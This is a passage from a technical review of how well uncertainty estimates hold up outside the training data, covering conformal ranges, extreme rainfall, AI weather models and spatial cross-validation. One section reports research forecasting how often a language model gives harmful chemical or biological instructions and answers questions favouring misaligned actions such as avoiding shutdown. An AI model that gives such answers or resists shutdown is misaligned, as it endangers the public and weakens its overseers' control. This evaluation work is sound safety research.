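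Gustafsson and colleagues tried a different rule that rejects an image if the network's internal description of it is unlike those of the training images. They set the threshold to reject 5% of familiar images. In the cell-counting test, the rule rejected 46% of the images, and a single network's coverage rose from 54% to 89%. On the heart images, it rejected 29%, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The gains were small on all six sets of real images, and the researchers could not say why. A high rate of abstention therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining ranges are reliable.

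### Tuning on familiar data

Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on the training data alone, because engineers usually have nothing else before they put a model to use. They then checked whether settings that improved the interval score on held-out training data also improved it on the test cases:

| Grade of shift | Rank correlation between the two gains | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
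| None | 0.33 | 59% of runs |
| Soft | 0.40 | 58% of runs |
| Hard | 0.04 | 49% of runs |

Under hard shift, tuning did no better than chance, and the choice of kernel had a large effect on the conformal Gaussian process, making its score 419% worse on the ship's turbine and 60% better on the buildings. Lawal and colleagues advise anyone who expects to extrapolate to report results for several kernels or architectures instead of a single tuned model.

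Good coverage on familiar data did not predict good coverage under new conditions either. For street air, the four methods checked month by month covered 93–97% of held-out hours from before December. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69–74% for the Gaussian process and 86–93% for the conformal quantile method.

### The same method with a different range

Comparing methods by name can mislead, because researchers build uncertainty ranges from the same method in different ways. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, mapped forest biomass in five regions from satellite images and scattered laser measurements taken from space. They divided each region into tiles about 11 kilometres wide, chose 15% of the tiles for testing, and kept every tile next to a test tile out of the training data.

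Their main method, a neural process, is a network that predicts a mean and a variance from the satellite data and from nearby laser measurements. For one region, Guaviare in Colombia, they compared it with a wide range of alternatives:

| Method | What sets the width | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If calibrated | | 68.3% | 95.4% |
| Neural process | Predicted scatter, given nearby measurements | 79.1% | 94.1% |
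| Random forest plus kriging | Variogram of the forest's errors | 79.4% | 94.1% |
| Quantile forest | Spread of outcomes in similar cases | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement and predicted noise | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| Boosted trees | Predicted quantiles | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement only | 41.8% | 69.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement only | 26.1% | 53.0% |
| Random forest | Disagreement between trees | 19.1% | 39.8% |

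The three methods at the bottom leave out the noise. Adding predicted noise to the deep ensemble raised its two-standard-deviation coverage from 70% to 90%. Leaving out the noise also explains why dropout does so badly here but covers 96% in the engineering tests without a shift, where the networks also predicted noise.

Even the fuller version of the ensemble was overconfident. Its errors were typically 1.76 times as large as its standard deviations implied, compared with 1.00 for the neural process and 0.98 for kriging. The ensemble also took ten times as long to train as the neural process. Kriging was slightly less accurate than the neural process, and it becomes very slow as measurements accumulate.

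Coverage also depends on a method's settings. The random forest in the table, which has typical settings, covered 19% of true values within one standard deviation, while one with 1,000 much deeper trees covered about 74%. *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (Amouzou and Lee, 2026) points out that dropout's ranges depend on the dropout rate and also on a penalty for large network weights and a width multiplier, which researchers often set by hand.

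In the other four regions, Young and Keshav tested only the neural process and some of the simpler methods. Two-standard-deviation coverage was 93–97% for the neural process across all five regions, 85–90% for boosted trees and 39–50% for the random forest.

These results are much better than those under hard shift, but the test was also much easier. Young and Keshav trained a separate model for each region, and did not test a model trained in Colombia, for example, on a forest in Maine. Each test tile was at most about 100 kilometres from the training tiles, with images from the same year. The neural process also relies on laser measurements near each prediction, and no equivalent measurements exist for an undrilled part of an oil field. The true values were themselves estimated from the laser data, and the ranges do not include the error in those estimates.

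### How few data sets support each finding

The studies agree that good coverage on familiar data does not last as conditions change. They agree much less about which method is best, and several of the more specific findings come from only one or two data sets:

| Finding | Shifted data sets behind it |
|---|---|
| Ranges calibrated on familiar data become too narrow | Six real and four synthetic image sets (Gustafsson and colleagues), and most of seven engineering sets (Lawal and colleagues) |
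| Ensembles do better than other networks | Most of the classification tasks (Ovadia and colleagues) and the real image sets on average, but not the engineering sets, where dropout had higher coverage with narrower ranges |
| Tree-based ranges freeze beyond the data | Predictions traced on one set (buildings), with coverage near zero on that set and one other (yachts) |
| Ranges remain reliable when a method can abstain | Three of the four engineering sets on which the weighted method answered any hard-shift cases, but not the real image sets |
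| Tuning on familiar data doesn't help under hard shift | Seven engineering sets, in one study |

The finding that tree models' predictions stop changing outside the range of the training data is better supported than the number of data sets suggests, because it follows from how trees make predictions. The rankings of the methods don't have this support. Lawal and colleagues repeated each test five times with different random splits, but repeating a test on the yacht data doesn't show how the methods would rank on other kinds of data. Three of their seven data sets come from simulators and one from a towing tank, and only the street-air data follow a real device in use over time.

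Rankings can be unstable even without a shift. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on five data sets, retraining each method on 50 random samples at each training-set size. With 50 training cases from the building data that Lawal and colleagues used, dropout had a better average CRPS than the deep ensemble, but with 200 the ensemble was better. On the concrete-strength data, the comparison was still undecided with 500 cases. A study that trains each method once on a small data set may therefore pick a winner by chance.

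Zhan and colleagues also found that measured coverage is unreliable with fewer than 100 training cases. The smallest training set under hard shift in the engineering tests had 154 cases, so none of these rankings can show which method would do best with four wells. Knowledge of the physics is a better guide to that choice. For instance, if engineers know that a quantity keeps rising beyond the data, they can rule out a tree-based model before testing.

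## Predicting events rarer than any in the data: record weather and language-model failures

A forecast can also extrapolate to outcomes more extreme than any in the data. The designer of a dam may need to know the rainfall expected once in 1,000 years but have only 50 years of measurements. A company that tests a language model on 1,000 prompts may want to know the worst answer it will give to a million prompts. In both cases, the forecaster has to estimate the tail of a distribution beyond the largest observed value.

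### A 1,000-year level from 50 years of data

Most days in a rainfall record are dry or have light rain, and they reveal little about the worst storms, which often have different causes. A curve fitted to every day will match the ordinary days, because there are so many of them, and may be badly wrong in the tail. Statisticians therefore usually pick a high threshold *u* and fit a curve only to the excesses above it. According to a theorem of extreme-value theory, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough, for most common distributions:

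P(*X* > *u* + *y* | *X* > *u*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

The scale *σ* sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape *ξ* sets how slowly the tail thins out. With a shape of zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/*σ*). A positive shape gives a heavier tail, and a negative one limits the outcome to at most *u* + *σ*/|*ξ*|.

If *λ* days a year exceed the threshold on average, the level exceeded once in *T* years is the one at which *λ* times this probability equals 1/*T*. Solving for it gives

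*x*_T = *u* + (*σ*/*ξ*)[(*λT*)^*ξ* − 1].

Suppose a gauge has recorded 100 days with more than 50 mm of rain in 50 years, so *λ* = 2, and the fit gives *σ* = 10 mm and *ξ* = 0.1. The 1,000-year level is then 50 + 100 × (2,000^0.1 − 1) = 164 mm. The usual large-sample formulas for maximum likelihood give these 80% ranges:

| Return period | Estimate | 80% range | Width | Width if the shape were known |
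|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 85 mm | 79–91 mm | 12 mm | 10 mm |
| 100 years | 120 mm | 98–142 mm | 44 mm | 20 mm |
| 1,000 years | 164 mm | 107–220 mm | 113 mm | 32 mm |

The 1,000-year estimate is roughly double the 10-year estimate, but its range is nine times as wide. More than 90% of the variance at 1,000 years comes from uncertainty about the shape parameter, which has a standard error of 0.11. With the same scale, increasing the shape from 0 to 0.2 raises the 10-year level from 80 to 91 mm and the 1,000-year level from 126 to 229 mm. An increase in the shape raises the level by more than an equal decrease lowers it, so a more accurate range would extend further upwards than the symmetric one in the table.

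These ranges assume that the climate stays the same and that 50 mm is a high enough threshold. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) fitted tails to very large sets of simulated weather, and its shape estimates for precipitation fell as the threshold rose. An engineer with 50 years of data can't raise the threshold very far without leaving too few storms to fit, and may therefore overestimate the 1,000-year level.

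### Storms removed from the training data

Machine-learned weather models face a similar problem, because they learn from a few decades of weather. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether such a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

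They retrained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, after deleting every moment when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data, and on data missing a random quarter but none of the strong cyclones. They forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones, with pressures below 970 hectopascals, using five networks for each version and 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

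The two comparison versions forecast the strengthening of the storms fairly well, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong cyclones, typical pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that it would weaken. None of its forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures. A few fell to 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable. The spread of the ensemble therefore did not reveal the error, and neither did the usual global accuracy scores, which were about the same for all versions.

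The training data still contained pressures this low in storms outside the tropics, but those storms work differently and did not help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the strong cyclones left in other oceans helped the model forecast many intense storms in the affected region, though usually less well than with the full data. FourCastNet seems to have applied what it learned from similar storms elsewhere, but to have been unable to extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones.

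Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limit because they learn in a similar way, but they tested only one model and one kind of event. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for rainfall. Its model, StormGen, was trained without the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, and still generated storms as long and intense as many of those left out. StormGen can help fill in a short rainfall record, but this test doesn't show that it would have predicted Harvey, because the model was given each storm's initial rainfall and instructed to produce an extreme storm.

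### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They counted a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier in 2020 than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set many records in neighbouring grid cells.

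The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near it. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation, and thought learned ensembles would probably have it too.

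But even a perfect forecaster can show this pattern. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and the forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The single-number forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38 °C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages 41.1 °C, so the forecast is 3.1 degrees too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, it is 4.7 degrees too low. Models trained to minimise squared error learn to predict this mean. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it predicts more extremes, including some that never happen. A test that includes only record-breaking days leaves out those false alarms.

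Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran other tests, including one limited to cases where HRES and a learned model had both forecast a record. HRES still did better. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, later repeated the comparison on a coarser grid. For jointly forecast heat records, the learned models were more accurate when measured against ERA5, and HRES was more accurate when measured against its own starting fields. This leaves little evidence of a structural limit for heat. The evidence is somewhat stronger for wind, where HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference, though not on jointly forecast ones.

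The choice of score can change which model appears to forecast records better. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the April study's lead author, HRES tended to win when only observed records were scored, while learned models generally won on scores that also count false alarms. Those scores are not neutral either, since one of them penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours cautious models. The differences came mainly from poor calibration, and much less from how well the forecasts distinguished days with records from other days.

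If the main fault is calibration, correcting it should help the learned models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used the same statistical method to convert each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. But the conversion used the same year of outcomes as the test, so the results show the models' potential, not what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

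### Whether the gap remains for ensembles

Learned ensembles forecast a range of outcomes, which avoids comparing a mean with a single simulation. Three studies from October 2026 compare them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble:

| Event | Learned ensembles compared with the physics-based one | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Record heat | Better at every lead time, but mixed when ERA5 supplies the truth | Wessel and colleagues |
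| Record heat and cold | Better at every lead time, with a shrinking lead | Van Velthoven and colleagues |
| Record wind | Three of four better at the old record, mixed far beyond it | Van Velthoven and colleagues |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Better for 78% and 90% of storms in 2025 | Chalumeau and colleagues |
| Peak wind in tropical cyclones | Worse, usually too weak | Chalumeau and colleagues |

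Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two of Google's AI ensembles on the heat records of 2022. In forecasts made three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for whether a record would be broken were 21% and 24% better than the physical ensemble's. Correcting the physical ensemble statistically, as weather services do, improved its score by only 14%.

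The learned ensembles were also well calibrated in the tail. For every record they forecast, 0.94 to 0.97 occurred, compared with 1.48 for the physical ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ones. The temperature should exceed every member of a calibrated 50-member ensemble on about 2% of all days, and more often on record days because they are unusually hot.

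The ensembles ranked the same against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but they did worse. About half of station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every member of the physical one. This is probably partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell smooths out differences between places inside it.

The choice of reference data matters a lot for records. In 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records by this definition and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. The physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead when ERA5 was treated as the truth. This makes the station measurements valuable, although both reference datasets also use them.

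Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on more extreme heat. Two days ahead, these scored 18–34% better than the physical ensemble at the old heat record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations above it, where the standard deviation is that of the hottest value in the same month of each year. But only 28 outcomes were that extreme, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The physical ensemble had forecast about eight times too many such events, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 outcomes alone, WeatherNext 2, one of Google's two ensembles, had an 18% worse CRPS than the physical ensemble.

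In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that learned ensembles still had trouble forecasting the intensity of tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability density to the observed position than the physical ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms. But it underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, and its spread was not well calibrated.

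Learned ensembles now match or mostly beat physical models at predicting record heat and cold, but physical models are still better at predicting peak winds in cyclones. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) reports that learned models that give a single forecast generally catch fewer heat extremes than ECMWF's model at 10 to 15 days, often because they smooth out the peaks.

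The good results for heat are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because the models learn from the whole globe and a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid. None of the three ensemble studies removed comparable events from the training data, so they don't show whether a learned ensemble could forecast a heatwave or storm unlike any it was trained on. One possible remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast learned model to pick out physical simulations heading towards an extreme, then running more simulations from those points. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a learned emulator with a physical climate model for this kind of search.

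### Rare answers from a language model

A language model can refuse a harmful request 999 times and answer it the next time, because it draws its answers at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability *p* that each prompt in a small test will produce a harmful answer, which gives more information than recording whether it did. They can estimate *p* even for prompts that have never produced a harmful answer, for example by calculating the probability the model assigns to a specific harmful text.

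Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%. But a few prompts are often much more dangerous than the rest, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the largest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. They convert each probability into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

and assume that the tail of the scores is exponential:

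log P(score > *ψ*) = *b* − *aψ*.

This is the generalised Pareto model with its shape fixed at zero. Setting the probability to 1/*n* gives the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, *ψ*ₙ = (log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converting back to a probability gives a power law,

−log *p*ₙ = *c* *n*^(−1/*a*), with *c* = e^(−*b*/*a*).

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases bring it to −2.67 and then −1.78, so the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should have a probability of about 1.7%.

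Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and compared them with much larger sets. The alternative was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. Here are the average errors in powers of ten:

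| Forecast | Ten highest scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The comparison supports using the largest values instead of the whole distribution. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50, although it includes some very large misses. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000. The tail method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal method's in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

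In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time. It also worked for multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, but a model may act differently in open-ended use than its answers to such questions suggest.

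The method gives a single figure without a range, and Jones and colleagues name uncertainty estimates as a possible improvement. The range would often be wide. In the example above, if the one-in-1,000 probability were 10⁻³·⁵ or 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 6.4% or 0.3%. These forecasts also assume that the shape parameter is zero, and in the rainfall example the shape was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

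More importantly, the method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. That assumption can fail because users may find new applications for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that was absent from the test, and the trick works 1% of the time. A million prompts will include about 100 attempts, with a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Reweighting the test prompts can't correct for this, because none of them used the trick. If the company updates the model, the probability of failure may also change for familiar prompts.

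### What later outcomes can check

Nobody can check an estimate of the 1,000-year rainfall level at one dam soon enough to be useful, because such a storm has only a 5% chance of occurring there in the next 50 years. A thousand gauges far enough apart to be independent would together record about one such storm a year. Those records can test the method on average, but not its estimate for any particular dam.

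Weather forecasters learn the outcome of every forecast within days, and they can score the probability they gave for a record even on days when no record occurs. This let researchers overturn the conclusion about record heat within months of its publication. But a year of global weather provided only 28 outcomes at the most extreme heat threshold, so testing calibration there will require longer archives.

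For language models, Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against prompt sets up to 900 times as large as the test set, but drew both from the same prompt generator. This checks whether the forecasts hold for more prompts, but not whether they hold when the users change. They did not test forecasts at the scale of a real deployment, which would take millions to billions of prompts.

A company could continue the check after release by estimating *p* for a sample of real prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the largest value as use grows. If that value rises faster than forecast, the company can act before a harmful answer appears. Counting harmful answers alone would be a weaker check, because some will go unnoticed. Once the company fixes a weakness or blocks a group of users, later outcomes no longer test the original forecast.

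## Validating a model for the place and time of use

Most teams have to decide whether to trust a model before they have outcomes from the place or period where they will use it, so they hold back some of their existing data to test it. They usually pick the held-out cases at random, but when samples are clustered and neighbouring samples resemble each other, this makes the model look better than it is.

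In the porosity example, two points had a correlation of 0.82 if they were 100 metres apart and 0.14 if they were 1,000 metres apart. Suppose a model contains no geology and predicts each held-out value only from the nearest measurement in the training data. The share of the variation it can explain (R²) is the square of the correlation, which is 67% at 100 metres and 2% at 1,000 metres. If the wells stand in tight groups, a random split leaves nearly every held-out well about 100 metres from a training well, so the model scores about 67%. But if most of the field is a kilometre from any well, the model can explain only about 2% of the variation there.

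### A forest map that lost its skill

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in a common method for mapping forest biomass, the mass of trees per hectare. They took inventory plots covering 11.8 million trees from logging concessions in five central African countries and averaged them into pixels one kilometre across, keeping about 28,000 pixels after filtering. They trained a random forest to predict biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

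| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters, held out one at a time | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82.0 |

The model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in cross-validation with random folds, but when the folds were spatial clusters, its error was only about 5% smaller than the error from always predicting the average.

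Ploton and colleagues also tested 1,000 random pixels one at a time, removing all the training pixels within a chosen radius of it. With nothing removed, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training pixel was 50 kilometres away, and to almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. A model that received only each pixel's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and climate variables seem to have worked mainly as a substitute for location, since they predicted a pixel's coordinates with a typical error of about 25 kilometres.

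Removing neighbours from the training data can also remove every example of the local climate, so that the model has to extrapolate in its inputs as well. Ploton and colleagues discarded test pixels where this pushed a variable outside its training range, so this extrapolation doesn't explain the drop. Modellers often check for spatial patterns in the errors, but that check would have missed the problem because the errors from the random folds had none.

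The same weakness may affect other maps. A global map of nematodes, which are tiny soil worms, had a reported R² of 0.86 with random folds, and Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 from coordinates alone. For biomass, they tested only one set of satellite variables, averaged over ten years, and don't rule out that seasonal changes would be more informative. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against random folds than against mapping biomass from space.

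### Ways to hold data back

In blocked cross-validation, modellers divide the map into squares or clusters of a size they choose and hold out one block at a time. Ploton and colleagues allowed clusters up to 150 kilometres across because biomass stayed correlated over about 120 kilometres. They concluded that even these clusters were too small to separate all the test pixels from correlated training data, because pixels near the edge of a cluster had close neighbours in the next one.

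Overlapping blocks can also put the same ground in both training and test data. Sialelli and colleagues therefore warn against splitting data by the standard tiles of the Sentinel-2 satellites, which overlap. *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* still uses blocked folds for the forests that Ploton and colleagues studied, testing its biomass models on spatial clusters, ten for most forest types.

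Buffered cross-validation excludes training data within a growing radius of each test point. This gives a curve of error against distance, instead of a single figure that depends on the block size. It is slow because every test point needs a new model at every radius. With 16 radii and 1,000 test pixels, Ploton and colleagues trained 16,000 models.

If a model will be used for a new region, machine or year, the natural test is to hold out a whole region, machine or year from training. For example, a team that wants to use a forest model in a new country can hold out each country in its data in turn. For forecasts, the training data should also come before the test data. A team might train on data up to 2020 and test on 2021, then train on data up to 2021 and test on 2022. If successive measurements resemble each other, the team should leave a gap between the training and test periods.

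Testing a model on held-out groups shows how it will perform on a new group only if the held-out groups resemble the new one. The street-air sensor in the engineering tests had data from March to November before its first winter. Holding out any of those months would not have tested the model on winter conditions, and coverage fell when winter came.

### Matching the distances

A map usually contains some places close to the samples and others far away. Mila, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, proposed testing the model at the same mixture of distances. Their method, NNDM, holds out one sample at a time and removes nearby training samples until the distances from held-out samples to their nearest training samples match those for places on the map. Removing too many would leave a poor model to test, so the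 software function *spatial_nndm_cv* lets users set a minimum share of the data to keep.

NNDM trains one model per sample, which is impractical for large data sets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted it to a small number of folds:

1. Measure the distance from each prediction location to its nearest sample.
2. Test whether the samples are closer to one another than the prediction locations are to the samples. If they aren't, use random folds.
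3. Otherwise, group the samples into clusters, and try up to 100 different numbers of clusters.
4. For each number, merge the clusters into the desired number of folds, and measure the distance from each held-out sample to the nearest sample outside its fold.
5. Choose the folds whose distances best match those in step 1.

The measure of mismatch, *W*, is the area between the two cumulative distributions of distance. If both lists contain the same number of distances, *W* is the average gap between them after sorting. Here is an invented example with four distances in each list:

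| | Distances to the nearest training sample (km) | *W* (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction locations | 5, 20, 50, 90 | |
| Random folds | 2, 3, 5, 10 | 36 |
| Large blocks | 60, 80, 110, 150 | 59 |
| Matched folds | 4, 15, 55, 80 | 5 |

The random folds make the test too easy and the large blocks make it too hard.

On 4,000 strongly clustered samples, the new version cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. In simulations of the Iberian Peninsula, it gave reasonably reliable error estimates for all five sampling patterns. The estimates tended to be closer to the true error when *W* was small, and *W* explained 60–73% of the variation in that gap. In a simulation covering much of Europe, *W* explained only 28%, and the estimates for strongly clustered samples were too optimistic. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues suggest that over such a large area, differences in the inputs may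 matter as well as geographic distance.

They recommend at least ten folds for evenly spread samples and four or five for strongly clustered ones, because fewer folds allow larger gaps. Two folds sometimes gave the best match but overstated the error, probably because each model had much less training data.

### The objection to spatial folds

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) agree that random cross-validation overestimates accuracy when samples are clustered, but argue that spatial cross-validation often underestimates it. A test that keeps every held-out point far from the training data leaves out the parts of the map close to a sample, where predictions tend to be best.

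They demonstrated this on a 928 by 1,642 kilometre rectangle of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error. They drew 500 cells as training data, trained a random forest, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

Random folds estimated the error almost without bias when the samples formed a regular grid or were scattered at random, but underestimated it when the samples were clustered. Both kinds of spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in all three patterns, and the buffered kind overestimated it severely.

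The size of the buffer helps explain this. Wadoux and colleagues followed Ploton and colleagues' procedure and set the radius to 350 kilometres, slightly above the distance over which biomass was correlated. With 500 samples on a regular grid, nearly every cell in the rectangle is within about 40 kilometres of a sample. The buffered test therefore measured the error at about nine times the largest distance that normally occurred on the map.

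Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead, which is a new set of test sites drawn at random from the whole mapped area. Every site must have a chance of selection, and that chance must be known for the sites drawn. The average error at the test sites is then an unbiased estimate of the map's average error, with a valid margin of error. This requires no assumption about spatial correlation. A test site may be right next to a training plot, because the sample includes such sites in about the same proportion as the map does.

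Sites need not all have the same chance of being selected. Suppose 80% of a map is lowland and 20% is mountain, and a team visits 50 random sites in each. If the model's 80% ranges contain the true value at 90% of the lowland sites and 60% of the mountain sites, weighting by area gives an estimated coverage for the whole map of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. The unweighted average of 75% would give the mountains too much influence.

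Few maps are checked against a probability sample. Sialelli and colleagues contrast WorldCereal, whose makers checked its global cropland layer this way, with ECHOSAT, a tree-height map evaluated on its own test set. Countries already hold systematic forest measurements that could help with such checks, but *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* notes that access is mostly restricted and that methods differ between countries. In an oil field, testing a model at a random site would mean drilling a well, which might cost more than $100 million.

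### The replies

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, accept that a probability sample is the best test of a map's average accuracy, but doubt that anyone will ever collect one for global maps that depend on fieldwork. Without one, they argue, the held-out cases should resemble those the model will have to predict. They also object to relying on one accuracy figure for a whole map, since it hides differences between continents and climate zones. A probability sample has the same problem unless it includes enough sites in each region to estimate accuracy there.

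All four researchers behind the objection also worked on another proposal. de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, kept the random folds but weighted each squared error by the inverse of the local sampling density:

RMSE = √(Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ² / Σ *w*ᵢ).

Suppose 90 of 100 plots are in one tenth of the area, where the typical error is 10 tonnes per hectare. The other ten are spread over the rest, where the typical error is 30. The overall error is √(0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 30²) = 13 tonnes per hectare if every plot counts equally, but √(0.1 × 10² + 0.9 × 30²) = 29 if plots are weighted by the area they represent.

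They tested this on maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, with five sampling patterns. Weighting worked well for moderately clustered samples and reduced the bias for strongly clustered ones. One pattern copied the layout of the central African plots, which left large regions of the map without samples, and weighting could not make up for those gaps. Blocked folds then came closest to the true error, though they were still slightly too optimistic for biomass. The critics' own results therefore support using spatial blocks for a layout like that of Ploton and colleagues.

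*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, May 2026) repeated the Amazon simulation and added two sampling patterns, a biased sample that missed some areas and a sample from a region entirely separate from the one to be mapped. Matched folds gave reliable estimates for the random, biased and clustered samples. When the model had to predict for a separate region, every kind of cross-validation underestimated the error. The estimates came closer to the true error when the comparison included only the area of applicability. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped develop the matched folds, so tests by other groups would be valuable, but the result agrees with the earlier simulations about where random and spatial folds fail.

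Much of the dispute arises because the two groups are asking different questions. Wadoux and colleagues want the average error of a finished map, including the easy places near samples, and they are right that test sites don't have to be far from training sites to estimate it. Ploton and colleagues wanted to know whether their variables could predict biomass where no plots were nearby, and the comparison with a coordinates-only model remains good evidence that the variables added very little.

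### Choosing a test by purpose

The choice depends on what the team will do with the model, and on how its samples lie relative to the places it wants to predict:

| Purpose | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a finished map, with money for new test sites | Probability sample of the whole area |
| The same, with existing samples spread evenly or at random | Random folds |
| The same, with clustered samples | Folds matched to the prediction distances, or weighted random folds if the clustering is moderate |
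| Use in a new region or on a new machine | Leave out whole regions or machines |
| Use in a later period | Train on earlier periods and test on later ones |
| Use in conditions unlike any in the data | New outcomes from those conditions |

Teams also use cross-validation to choose a model's settings and input variables. They should choose these using the kind of split that suits the model's purpose, because random folds can favour settings that help the model memorise places. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer recommend setting aside another test set, separated in the same way, for the final estimate. The chosen settings will have done well partly by luck on the data used to choose them.

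### Testing the ranges

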